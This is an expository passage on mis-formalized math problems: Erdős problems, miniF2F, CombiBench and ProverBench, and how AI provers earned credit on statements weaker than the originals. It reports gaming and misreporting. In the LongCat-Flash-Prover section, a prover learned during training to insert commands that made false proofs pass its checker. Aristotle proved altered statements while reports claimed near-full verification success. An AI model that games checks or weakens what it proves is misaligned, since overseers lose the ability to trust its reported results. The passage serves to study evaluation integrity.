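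Aristotle's answer was nevertheless correct. The Lean file records the conjecture as false, and it is false with or without the extra hypothesis. Someone who compared only the answer with the literature would have found agreement and might have credited Aristotle with formalizing the 1994 result. They would have had to compare the counterexamples to see that Aristotle's used none of the 1994 construction.

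For Green's problem 58, contributors to Formal Conjectures excluded small cases by requiring N to be sufficiently large. The same requirement here would have turned a false conjecture into a true theorem, because Ahlswede and Khachatrian later proved, in *Maximal sets of numbers not containing k + 1 pairwise coprime integers*, that for every k Erdős's set is the largest possible once N is large enough relative to k. Requiring only that N is at least the k-th prime removes the cases at 2 and keeps the case at 212.

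### Problem 918: "at most ℵ₀" and "ℵ₀"

Problem 918 is about infinite graphs. The number of natural numbers is ℵ₀, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two infinite sizes. The question is whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. Such a graph would need ℵ₂ colours, although ℵ₀ colours would be enough for any part with fewer vertices.

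The draft Lean statement followed Erdős's 1969 paper, which omits "at most", and required each of these subgraphs to have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the difference from the 1968 paper by Erdős and Hajnal was noticed only after people on the website and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover, had found trivial solutions.

With "exactly ℵ₀", a proof of a few lines shows that no such graph exists. Take any ℵ₁ vertices of the graph and colour the subgraph on them with ℵ₀ colours, so that neighbours have different colours. If each colour were used on only countably many vertices, there would be only ℵ₀ vertices altogether, so some colour is used on ℵ₁ of them. The subgraph on those ℵ₁ vertices has no edges and therefore needs only one colour, but the draft required it to need ℵ₀.

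This argument would apply to a graph of any size from ℵ₁ upwards. It never uses the requirement that the whole graph has chromatic number ℵ₂, which is what makes the original question difficult. With "at most ℵ₀", the argument fails at its last step because a subgraph that needs only one colour is allowed.

The 1969 paper and the website also dropped the word "induced". Erdős and Hajnal had written of induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between the chosen vertices. Without this word, "exactly ℵ₀" is even easier to refute, because one can choose ℵ₁ vertices and delete every edge between them. The website's commenters dealt with that case, whereas AlphaProof solved the induced version in the draft.

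After the correction to "at most", it makes no difference whether the subgraphs are induced. Deleting edges never increases the number of colours a graph needs, so if all the induced subgraphs satisfy the bound, the others do too. Only the missing "at most" changed the problem. As with problem 124, comparing the Lean code with its source would not have revealed the error, because the source also omitted those words.

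### Using a counterexample to correct a statement

A small counterexample is much more useful for checking a statement than a failed proof search, which looks like any failure on a hard problem. The checker can substitute the counterexample's values into the statement and compare each clause with the intended problem. With N = k = 2, it takes a minute to see that the set {1, 2} is a counterexample only because it has too few elements to break the rule. In problem 918, the edgeless subgraph satisfies every requirement except "exactly ℵ₀", which shows where the words are missing.

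A short proof can help in the same way if one looks at what it uses. The interval proof for problem 480 works for any positive constant, although Newman's conjecture is about the constant's value. The interval lengths depend on the position of a term, not on the distance between two terms, which suggests that the subscript in the formal statement is wrong.

Sometimes this check finds nothing wrong. Problem 198 concerns Sidon sets, in which no two different pairs of members have the same sum. Erdős asked whether the numbers outside a Sidon set must include an infinite arithmetic progression. AlphaProof found a counterexample almost as short as the ones above, the set of all numbers (n + 1)! + n, which begins 1, 3, 8, 27, 124.

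Each member is more than twice the one before, so this is a Sidon set. It also contains a member of every progression a, a + d, a + 2d and so on, so no progression lies entirely outside it. Putting n = a + d gives the member (a + d + 1)! + a + d, which is a plus a multiple of d because d divides the factorial. The counterexample answers the question Erdős asked and doesn't rely on a zero, an empty set or an unusual reading of a word. The website gained an explicit example, and the question didn't need to be corrected.

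Aristotle's disproof of problem 488, which concerns the multiples of a finite set of numbers, was not surprising either, because a human counterexample was already known. The disproof alone was therefore no reason to doubt the statement. Problem 56 also had a known counterexample, but the new one was so much smaller that the two almost certainly answered different questions.

When a counterexample reveals an error, the correction often reaches the original source. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its contributors pass on their findings, and that this regularly prompts Bloom to clarify the wording on the Erdős Problems website.

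A correction must rule out more than the counterexample someone found. If contributors had excluded only N = 2 in problem 56, the conjecture would still have failed for k = 3 and N = 4. In problem 480, adding the condition n ≠ 0 would block any proof that relies on division by zero. But if the code still subtracts x(n), the proof with intervals works unchanged, and a prover could solve the corrected statement almost as easily as the original.

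## Erdős problems 728, 125 and 741: statements corrected and then proved again

A prover may still be able to solve a problem after its statement is corrected, so finding an error in the statement does not show that the intended problem is hard. In the first half of 2026, AI systems answered one reading of each of Erdős problems 728, 125 and 741(i), the first part of problem 741. Mathematicians then replaced those readings, and the same systems answered the new versions.

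### Problem 728: a missing upper limit

Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. Read literally, it asks:

- Let ε be a small positive number and C any positive number. Are there whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b is larger than n + C log n?

The answer is trivially yes. If a = b = n, then a + b − n is also n, and the condition is that n!·n! divides itself. Both a and b are larger than εn whenever ε is below 1. The last requirement becomes n > C log n, which is true for every large n.

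Even a = b = n = 1 is a solution, because log 1 is 0. The flaw in problem 56 came from small numbers, but here requiring n to be large would remove this one solution and leave infinitely many others.

The corrected Lean statement, on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, adds an upper limit:

*a + b < n + C′ log n, for any C′ larger than C*

If a = b = n, then a + b − n = n, which soon outgrows any multiple of log n. The statement must also hold however close C′ is to C, so no finite list of small solutions can settle it.

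There is good evidence, including the logarithm, that the authors had this upper limit in mind. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a related problem that Erdős published in 1968, in which a!·b! must divide n! alone. Erdős proved that a + b can then exceed n by at most a constant multiple of log n, and that an excess of this order occurs. Problem 728 multiplies n! by (a + b − n)!, so it is natural to ask whether the excess can now be any multiple of log n.

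The lower limits on a and b are another clue. If a = n, the condition is that n!·b! divides n!·b!, which is true for every b, so any b slightly larger than C log n would work. Requiring b to be larger than εn rules out a = n only if the excess, which here equals b, has to stay close to log n. Without an upper limit on the excess, the requirement serves no purpose, because a larger b still works.

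### From partial result to accepted proof

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a contributor to the Erdős Problems forum, announced a Lean proof. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, had written an argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle had used it to produce the Lean version.

Barreto's proof was not the one-line answer with a = b = n, but it settled only one interpretation of the website's wording, which was vague at the time. Sothanaphan recounts that the forum's participants discussed what Erdős had meant and agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

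Barreto later explained that the first argument had dropped the factor (a + b − n)!. Such an argument proves that a!·b! divides n!, which is possible only when C is small, by Erdős's 1968 theorem.

On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could handle arbitrarily large C, the version the forum now regarded as the problem. The model revised its argument, and Aristotle produced a formal proof from it on 6 January. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on problem 124, then used it to simplify the proof.

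Some participants thought that a person had pointed out the discarded factor to the model, which would mean the AI systems had not solved the problem on their own. Barreto replied that the model had noticed the factor itself. Tao supported that account, and problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians generally accepted as fully solved by AI without human help or an earlier solution in the literature, although people had chosen which statement to prove.

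That choice also affects how impressive the result is. Tao wrote that Erdős had misstated the problem and that the website's community had worked out the intended version only in the preceding months, which helps explain why nobody had published a solution. A forum participant known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving, found none this time.

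Forum participants then asked Carl Pomerance, who had published a paper on similar questions in 2015. On 11 January he replied that modifying the argument in that paper should give a similar result, and he soon wrote it up. Known methods were enough to solve the corrected problem, but hardly anyone had seen it stated correctly.

### How the proof of problem 728 works

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the excess a + b − n is k. Write "x choose y" for the number of ways to choose y things from x. Dividing both sides of the condition by m!·m!·k! turns it into:

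*(m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m)*

For m = 3 and k = 2, this means that 10 divides 20. In the original notation, where a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, it means that 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440.

One number divides another if every prime p divides the second at least as many times as it divides the first. Ernst Kummer proved that p divides (2m choose m) as many times as one has to carry when adding m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in base 2, and adding 11 to 11 involves two carries, so 2 divides (6 choose 3) = 20 twice.

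On the left, p divides (m + k choose k) at most as many times as it divides whichever of m + 1, m + 2, …, m + k is divisible by the highest power of p. This bound uses the extra factor (a + b − n)!, which is k! here and cancels most of the contribution of the other k − 1 numbers.

The task is now to find an m that involves many carries in every base p but has no unusually divisible number among the next k.

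1. Primes above 2k need no special choice of m. If pᴶ divides m + i for some i up to k, then the last J digits of m in base p are all larger than p/2. Each of them causes a carry, so there are at least J carries.
2. For a prime up to 2k, a digit of at least p/2 always causes a carry. In a typical m, between a third and a half of the digits are that large, which gives far more carries than the proof needs.
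3. Some m between M and 2M have too few large digits, and some are followed by a number that is divisible by too high a power of p. The proof counts these exceptions for all primes up to 2k. If k is about c log M, for any fixed c, and M is large enough, the exceptions do not use up all the numbers between M and 2M. At least one suitable m remains.

Choosing c between C and C′ gives the required excess. The proof relies on the factor that distinguishes problem 728 from the 1968 theorem, so a reader can see that it addresses the intended question. The answer a = b = n relies only on the missing upper limit.

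### Three meanings of "density"

Problems 125 and 741(i) had no missing condition. Both used the word "density", which has several meanings.

The natural density of a set of positive integers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. If the fraction does not settle towards a single value, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density and an upper density, which are the smallest and largest values that the fraction approaches again and again.

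The numbers with an odd number of digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on) make up 1/11 of the numbers up to 99, about 10/11 of those up to 999, 1/11 of those up to 9,999, and about 10/11 of those up to 99,999. Their lower density is 1/11 and their upper density is 10/11. The set therefore has positive density if "density" means lower or upper density, but not if it means natural density, which doesn't exist for this set.

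### Problem 125: sums of powers of 3 and powers of 4

Problem 125 comes from the same 1996 paper as the conjecture behind problem 124. The question is whether the integers that can be written as a sum of distinct powers of 3 and distinct powers of 4 have positive density. For these two bases, the fractions in problem 124 add up to 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Since this is less than 1, infinitely many integers cannot be written this way.

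There was some reason to expect this, because up to a large number x there are roughly x^0.63 sums of powers of 3 and x^0.5 sums of powers of 4. That makes about x^1.13 pairs, more than enough to cover a fixed share of the numbers up to x if the sums don't coincide too often. In *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4*, Hasler and Melfi (2024) attribute to Erdős the conjecture that the set has "positive asymptotic density", a phrase that usually refers to natural density.

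Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built AlphaProof Nexus, the prover that answered the question, and describe it in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Its language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a Lean proof and revises it in response to Lean's error messages. The fullest version can also pass individual steps to AlphaProof. The researchers ran AlphaProof Nexus on the 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available, and it solved nine, including problem 125 and both parts of problem 741.

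AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for problem 125 with "density" read as natural density. Because this wording was too loose, it was changed to "lower density", which makes a negative answer harder to prove. A set has no positive natural density if the fraction of integers up to N that belong to it keeps moving between 0.3 and 0.4 as N grows. Proving that the lower density is 0 requires showing that this fraction gets arbitrarily close to 0 for arbitrarily large N.

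The prover solved this version too, and again the answer was no. The proof starts from powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The powers of 3 below 243 add up to 121, and the powers of 4 below 256 add up to 85. Together they reach at most 206, so the numbers from 207 to 242 are missing.

Pomerance's argument about problem 124 used a single gap like this at each coincidence. The new proof shows that the gap repeats:

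1. Let 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ be two powers that nearly coincide, both about equal to M. Take any sum of powers of 3 and 4, and separate the powers below M from the rest.
2. The powers below M contribute at most about M/2 + M/3, or 5M/6.
3. The rest is close to M·y, where y is itself a sum of different powers of 3 and 4.
4. So the reachable numbers lie in stretches of length about 5M/6, one for each reachable y. If some fraction of the numbers up to N is reachable, the fraction up to M·N is only about 5/6 as large.

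The third step requires the two powers to be very close compared with M/N. A standard theorem guarantees such pairs for every N, so one can repeat the argument at larger and larger scales. Each round multiplies the fraction by a number below 1, and the fraction comes arbitrarily close to 0.

The result doesn't determine the upper density. Commenters on the problem's forum page pointed out that either the fraction tends to 0, or it exceeds some positive value infinitely often, in which case the set has no natural density.

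In ordinary language the whole proof takes about a page, although the question had been open since 1996 and several papers had dealt with it. The statement was correct, so the short proof was not a sign of an error. The proof was also not easy for AI systems to find. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that neither AlphaProof alone nor versions of the system with smaller language models could solve the problem. Problem 125 was one of two on which the fullest version clearly outperformed the simpler ones.

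### Problem 741(i): from "no" to "yes"

For a set A of natural numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. Problem 741(i) is to decide whether every A for which A + A has positive density can be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density.

AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer is no for natural density. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant positive upper density. After the wording changed, the same system proved that the answer is yes.

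The two results don't conflict. In problem 741(i), "density" appears both in the assumption about A + A and in the conclusion about the two parts. Changing the kind of density changes both, so an answer for one kind does not carry over to another. In problem 125 the word appears only once, and a set with lower density 0 cannot have positive natural density.

The proof for upper density divides the number line into blocks, each much longer than all the earlier ones together. Members of A go into A₁ if they lie in the first, third or fifth block and so on, and into A₂ otherwise. At the end of an odd-numbered block, A₁ contains all the recent members of A. Sums that involve an older member are too few to matter if A is sparse, so A₁ + A₁ contains most of A + A up to that point. At the end of an even-numbered block, the same is true of A₂ + A₂. (If A itself has positive upper density, a simpler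 version of the argument is enough.)

Both sets of sums therefore make up a substantial fraction of the numbers up to N for infinitely many N, which is enough for positive upper density. But by the end of each odd-numbered block, A₂ has gained no members for a very long stretch, so A₂ + A₂ contains almost none of the numbers up to that point. If the blocks grow fast enough, A₂ + A₂ has lower density 0, so the construction cannot answer the question for lower density.

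Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open Erdős problems, list that version of problem 741(i) as still open. They note that the website marks problem 741 as solved although "density" required interpretation, whereas they count problem 125 as unambiguously resolved. The known answers are:

| Meaning of "density" | Problem 125 | Problem 741(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | No | No |
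| Lower | No | Open |
| Upper | Open | Yes |

### Green's problem 57: asking the author

AlphaProof Nexus also worked on problem 57 from Ben Green's list of open problems. The problem concerns functions on an abelian group, a set with an addition in which order doesn't matter. Green asks whether two spaces of such functions, each with a kind of quadratic structure, are the same.

The system solved the problem for real-valued functions. The researchers asked Green, who told them that the intended challenge was the complex-valued case.

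The system did not immediately solve that case. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample on the cyclic group of order 3 (0, 1 and 2 with addition modulo 3) and produced a linear test that appeared to distinguish the two spaces. Floating-point arithmetic is approximate, so this was only a candidate. The researchers stated in Lean that the candidate disproves the intended conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it, so the two spaces are different.

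The first result correctly answered a question that Green had not meant to ask. Without Green's reply, the researchers would have had to guess from the text whether the real case was enough.

### Who decides what Erdős meant

Erdős is no longer alive to clarify what he meant. Bloom decides the wording on the website, usually after a discussion on its forum, and the maintainers of Formal Conjectures decide the wording of the Lean statement. The people running a prover take part in these discussions and have an interest in the outcome.

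The main argument for keeping to the printed wording is that a solver can answer only the question as printed. Alexeev had defended the proof of problem 124 on similar grounds. If people can replace a problem whenever a machine solves it, machines will never get credit for solving one.

The participants in the thread on problem 728, however, did not think that answering one possible reading settled what Erdős had asked. A literal reading can also make a research problem trivial, as it does here by allowing a = b = n. Rewriting the problem changes the statement on the website, but the new statement may be the one Erdős intended.

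The evidence is strong for problem 728, because the 1968 theorem and the otherwise useless lower limits both point to an excess of about log n, and both are decades older than any AI proof. It is weaker for problem 741(i), because the versions with lower and upper density are both serious questions, and the choice between them rests largely on Bloom's judgement of what Erdős probably meant.

The forum agreed on the intended version of problem 728 before GPT-5.2 Pro attempted it, and Bloom proposed upper density for problem 741(i) before AlphaProof Nexus solved that version. This order counts against the idea that people choose whichever version the prover can solve, because neither version had been proved when it was chosen.

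Proving even a well-supported reconstruction may leave part of the question open. Sothanaphan describes problem 728 as asking how large the excess can be. On that reading, showing that it can reach a multiple of log n is only a partial answer. Tao noticed that the same proof allows an excess of up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c. This grows faster than any multiple of log n. Pomerance's note proves this for c = 0.8, and nobody has shown that it is the limit. Google DeepMind writes, with suitable caution, that the proof "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

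People can avoid some of these disputes by choosing an interpretation before a prover starts. Several problems for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contained more than one candidate question. For each problem, Bloom chose the question that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Choosing in advance prevents anyone from changing the question after seeing an answer, but it still depends on one person's judgement, and a preference for the hardest version could make a problem harder than Erdős intended.

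*Formal Conjectures* never changes a release after publication, so that benchmark results stay comparable. If someone finds an error, the correction goes into the next release, and the old one keeps the faulty statement. A prover's score on the old release therefore still refers to the same statements, but a solved statement may not be the problem its author intended.

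## Competition benchmarks: provers credited for statements easier than the originals

People read the proof when a prover solves an open problem, but a script scores its solutions to benchmark problems. Every problem in a competition benchmark already has a known solution, so nobody is surprised when a strong prover finds a proof, and a proof that exploits a faulty statement looks like any other success.

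### miniF2F: simplified problems

miniF2F is a set of 488 problems, many of them from mathematics competitions, each in English and in Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the two versions of every problem and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. They classed 81 of the originals as excessively simplified, 88 as simplified and 16 as unprovable.

Some statements are clearly too weak. One problem is to find the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC, where A, M and C are non-negative integers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, but the Lean version requires only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, not that some choice of numbers reaches it.

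Other cases are debatable. A 1990 competition problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The Lean version assumed that the denominators are not zero, and Ospanov and colleagues removed those assumptions because the English text doesn't mention them. But on paper, nobody would count a number that makes a denominator zero as a solution. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the prover now has to rule out three cases that don't arise on paper. Some of the added difficulty in the corrected benchmark therefore comes from Lean's conventions.

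Ospanov and colleagues gave five provers 32 attempts at each statement. On the 81 excessively simplified problems, the provers solved:

| Prover | Original statements | Corrected statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 47 | 17 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 59 | 22 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 61 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66 | 44 |
| Goedel-V2 | 73 | 55 |

The strongest prover, Goedel-V2, still solved 55 of the corrected problems, so in most cases it did not need the simplification. The weakest prover lost almost two thirds of its successes. Goedel-V2 also solved nine of the 16 problems that had been unprovable before the correction. Even so, its score on the test half of the benchmark fell from 82.0% to 74.2%.

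Olympiad contestants start from the text of the problem. Ospanov and colleagues imitated this by having one model translate each English problem into Lean and another prove the translation. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. When the researchers gave no credit for proofs of oversimplified statements, the figure dropped to 49.2%.

With the corrected problems, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. Human checkers judged about 91% of the translations correct both before and after the correction, so better translation does not explain the smaller gap. Much of the original loss probably came from English texts that had simplified the problems, since a faithful translation would keep those simplifications.

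The paper's abstract describes an improvement from 40% to 70%, but these figures seem to come from two different provers. For either prover alone, the improvement is about 20 percentage points.

### CombiBench: a word that cannot have a smallest period

The simplified miniF2F problems still required some mathematics, but an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, included a formalized olympiad problem that required almost none.

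Problem C6 on the 2011 IMO shortlist concerns an infinite periodic word made of the letters a and b, whose smallest period N is larger than 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. For example, …abbabbabb… has smallest period 3, which is larger than 2¹, so it must have at least one ubiquitous word. The word b qualifies because ba, bb and ab all appear.

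The Lean version has one hypothesis that the infinite word W has period N, and another that no smaller number is a period:

```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

N′ can be 0 here. In Lean, W has period c if every letter of W is the same as the letter c places along. This is always true when c is 0, so every word has period 0 and no word satisfies the hypothesis.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a proof that a model found:

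1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2. N is larger than that, so 0 is smaller than N.
2. By the hypothesis, 0 is therefore not a period of W.
3. But 0 is a period of W, by the definition of a period.
4. The existence of n ubiquitous words follows from this contradiction.

The proof never uses the definition of "ubiquitous". CombiBench has since corrected the statement by requiring the smaller period to be greater than 0.

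A program can detect this kind of proof. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary claim and reruns the same proof. If Lean still accepts it, the proof did not depend on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

The researchers added this check after incorrectly formalizing a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. When a model translated the Lean version back into English, the result appeared to match the source. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of the hypotheses could not both be true.

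### An audit of five benchmarks

The CombiBench example comes from an audit that Ammanamanchi and colleagues published in June 2026. They examined 13 released versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, containing 10,318 problems in total. Their programs search Lean statements for risky operations, such as division or subtraction of natural numbers, and try to prove that each one is safe. If a statement divides by b, for instance, they try to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero, and issue a warning if they fail.

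The audit sorts defects into three categories:

- **Fidelity.** The Lean statement differs from the problem. An early CombiBench statement claimed that the midpoints between 997 points in the plane include at least 1,991 different points, but forgot to say that the 997 points are distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint.
- **Evaluation.** The scoring software accepts something that is not a proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in a command called `apply?` could make a theorem appear to succeed although the kernel had never checked it. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.
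- **Maintenance.** The source is wrong, or the benchmark has changed over time. One ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the general solution of an equation, so even a perfect translation would be wrong. Several versions of miniF2F are in use, with different corrections, and papers often don't specify which one they used.

The programs produced 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction. The total is not an error rate, because it counts different versions of the same problem separately, one statement can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. The researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms.

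The audit describes 398 of the findings as mechanically proven, but 199 of these are axioms in ProverBench files. An axiom is a serious flaw in a benchmark because a prover can cite it without proof, but its presence doesn't show that a statement is false or vacuous. The clearest cases are the 79 findings with a counterexample.

No program of this kind can detect that a statement omits half of the question. To find such errors, the researchers asked language models to compare the Lean code with the English text. On 92 labeled problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but 70% of the errors it reported were false positives. People still have to read the statements, as contributors did in the audit of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures.

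Faulty statements can lower a score as well as raise it. The 20 unprovable statements that Ammanamanchi and colleagues later corrected had counted as failures for both provers they tested. Repairing weakened statements in ProofNet, by contrast, reduced the scores. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score does not show that the statements are sound.

Some researchers now inspect statements before they count results. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes ArXivLean, a benchmark that checks that each Lean theorem is not a weakened form of the original claim. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) counts two solutions as failures because they answered only a weakened statement that the researchers themselves had written.

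Corrections can create new problems if a prover's developers make them alone. For *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the company Meituan used its own model's versions in place of official benchmark statements that it considered inconsistent. These versions may well be more accurate, but they make the scores harder to compare with those of other provers.

### Aristotle on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő

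A prover that also writes the formal statement can change the problem without anyone editing a benchmark. In March 2026, Igor Rivin's *From 67% to 97%* tested Aristotle on 823 problems from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle produced a complete proof that Lean accepted for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the statements matched the original problem, so it had proved a different statement for about 250 problems.

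One problem is to prove that the weights 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number on a pair of scales in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that there is a way, but not that it is the only one. In Rivin's other two examples, Aristotle proved some supporting facts and never stated the main theorem. The files passed because they contained no errors and no `sorry`.

An earlier report from the same project, *From 2.8% to 100%* (2026), shows how easy this is to miss. In January it announced "100% verification success" on 80 problems from the same book and concluded that Aristotle had largely removed the difficulty of formalization. The report praised Aristotle for correcting errors in the statements it received, but did not report how many corrected statements still matched the book.

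Rivin does not explain in his March post how he judged whether a statement matched. He probably used a language model, as he had three days earlier in *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (2026). There, Claude Opus 4.6 read each problem, the book's solution and the statements seven models had written, and judged each statement. That test covered 317 problems and did not include Aristotle.

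If Rivin used the same method in March, the 67.3% is only a rough estimate:

- In the earlier test, 64 of the 317 problems had garbled text or a solution to a different problem, usually because of scanning errors. A mismatch in such a case is not the prover's fault.
- The judge gave only partial credit to one statement that Rivin himself calls mathematically equivalent to the original.
- Language models can also be too lenient. In the miniF2F study, an automated judge approved 97.5% of one model's translations of the test problems, whereas human experts approved 62.7%.

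Rivin was also promoting his own system, for which he reports 97.4%.

A smaller test with human reviewers gave a better result for Aristotle. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked it to formalize 60 statements from university textbooks. Three reviewers, who did not know the automated verdicts, examined the 59 results it returned, and the majority judged 47 of them faithful. Of the 12 failures, six did not compile, and Lean accepted the other six although they did not match the textbook statements. The problems were different from Rivin's, so the two results don't contradict each other, and both tests show that Aristotle sometimes changes the problem.

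Newer models make fewer such errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 227 textbook statements. An automated judge rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, but two other AI systems, one of them also Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed those 54 more closely and found real translation errors in only four. The review did not cover the translations the judge had accepted, and both tested models may have seen the textbooks in training.

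The same study shows how a translation can stop matching the original problem. GPT-5.2, working alone, wrote 54 statements that compiled, and two automated judges accepted 45 of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 statements compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. Lean's error messages help a model write valid code, but they don't show when a change has altered the statement's meaning.

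### What a prover can learn from a faulty statement

Developers train many provers by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In *Seed-Prover* (2025), the reward is 1 if the model proves the formal statement and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, the four-step argument about period 0 earns the same reward as a real solution to the olympiad problem.

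Faulty statements can easily enter training data because people rarely write thousands of Lean problems by hand. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) used an AI system to translate a large collection of problems into Lean and kept the statements that a prover solved in one eighth to one half of its attempts. Seed-Prover's developers excluded problems that the model solved more than a quarter of the time.

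Limits like these remove a statement if the prover nearly always finds the loophole, but keep it if the prover finds the loophole only occasionally. Training can do the most harm in the second case, because the model can still learn to find the loophole more often.

The incentive is stronger if the model writes both the statement and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model can then earn its reward by writing a weak or vacuous specification, which is easy to satisfy.

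Provers can learn to exploit flaws in the checking software. During the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, the success rate jumped at around the 80th step. Meituan's researchers found that their checker verified the target theorem was unchanged but let the model edit the code around it. The model had learned to add commands and definitions that made false proofs pass.

The researchers wrote a stricter checker, resumed training from step 80, and compared the two models on 1,024 training problems. The model that had continued with the old checker passed the basic test on 97.9% of them, but only 27.9% of its proofs passed the strict one. The model with the corrected reward passed the basic test on 69.8%, and 48.7% of its proofs passed the strict one. The false proofs had inflated the score, and the model that learned to produce them also found fewer real ones.

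These flaws were in the checker, not the statements. It is reasonable to expect training to reward flaws in statements in the same way, but this is an inference rather than a measured result.

An experiment with code gives some reason for doubt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models rewarded when their programs passed a set of tests, some of which also accepted wrong programs. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the models still improved.

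Provers might learn tricks for proving faulty Lean statements more readily than the models in that experiment learned to write wrong programs that pass tests. A trick such as setting a variable to 0 works on many faulty statements, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless for another, so a model has little to learn from it.

A prover with this tendency can be useful if someone reads its results. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system worked through several chapters of Terence Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis and found four exercises that were false as written, with a counterexample for each.

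## Trying to prove the negation: filters used when formal problem sets are built

Aristotle came across the four false exercises while working through Tao's textbook. People who build large sets of formal problems look for false statements deliberately. They use a prover to try to prove the negation of each statement, and sometimes also to try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. If either attempt succeeds, they discard or rewrite the statement.

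### Vacuous passes, counterexample finders and Gödel's axioms

Hardware engineers ran into a similar problem in the 1990s when they used programs to check whether a circuit design met a formal specification of how it should behave. For example, a specification may require that every request is eventually granted. A design in which nothing ever sends a request meets this specification, but that doesn't show how the design handles requests.

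In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the circuit's surroundings.

Programs can detect a vacuous pass by looking for a part of the specification that makes no difference to the result. *Beyond LLM Judge* applies a similar check to Lean proofs by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary claim.

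The proof assistant Isabelle has two tools that catch false statements before anyone spends time trying to prove them. Quickcheck evaluates a statement on many small or random values and reports any that make it false. Nitpick searches for a small finite structure in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion doesn't. Both work best when a counterexample is small.

An automated prover can also find a contradiction among axioms that people have studied for decades. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used a prover called LEO-II to examine Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. LEO-II derived a contradiction from the axioms in Gödel's 1970 manuscript. The cause was a condition missing from a definition:

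1. Gödel calls a property an essence of a thing if it entails every property that the thing has. He did not require the thing to have the essence itself.
2. A property that nothing can have, such as being different from itself, entails every property. It is therefore an essence of everything.
3. By another of Gödel's definitions, a thing exists necessarily only if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it.
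4. Nothing can have the property in step 2, so nothing can exist necessarily. But the axioms imply that something can.

Like the mistake in `HasOddCoeffs`, this one involves a condition that nothing satisfies. The better-known version of the argument, by the logician Dana Scott, includes the missing condition. Nitpick found a structure that satisfies all of Scott's axioms, so they are consistent.

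### Three searches for each statement

Filters for Lean statements use a prover in a similar way. A complete filter has four steps:

1. Check that the statement compiles with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. Keep the hypotheses, replace the conclusion with `False`, and ask the prover for a proof. If it finds one, the hypotheses contradict each other. This is the contradiction test.
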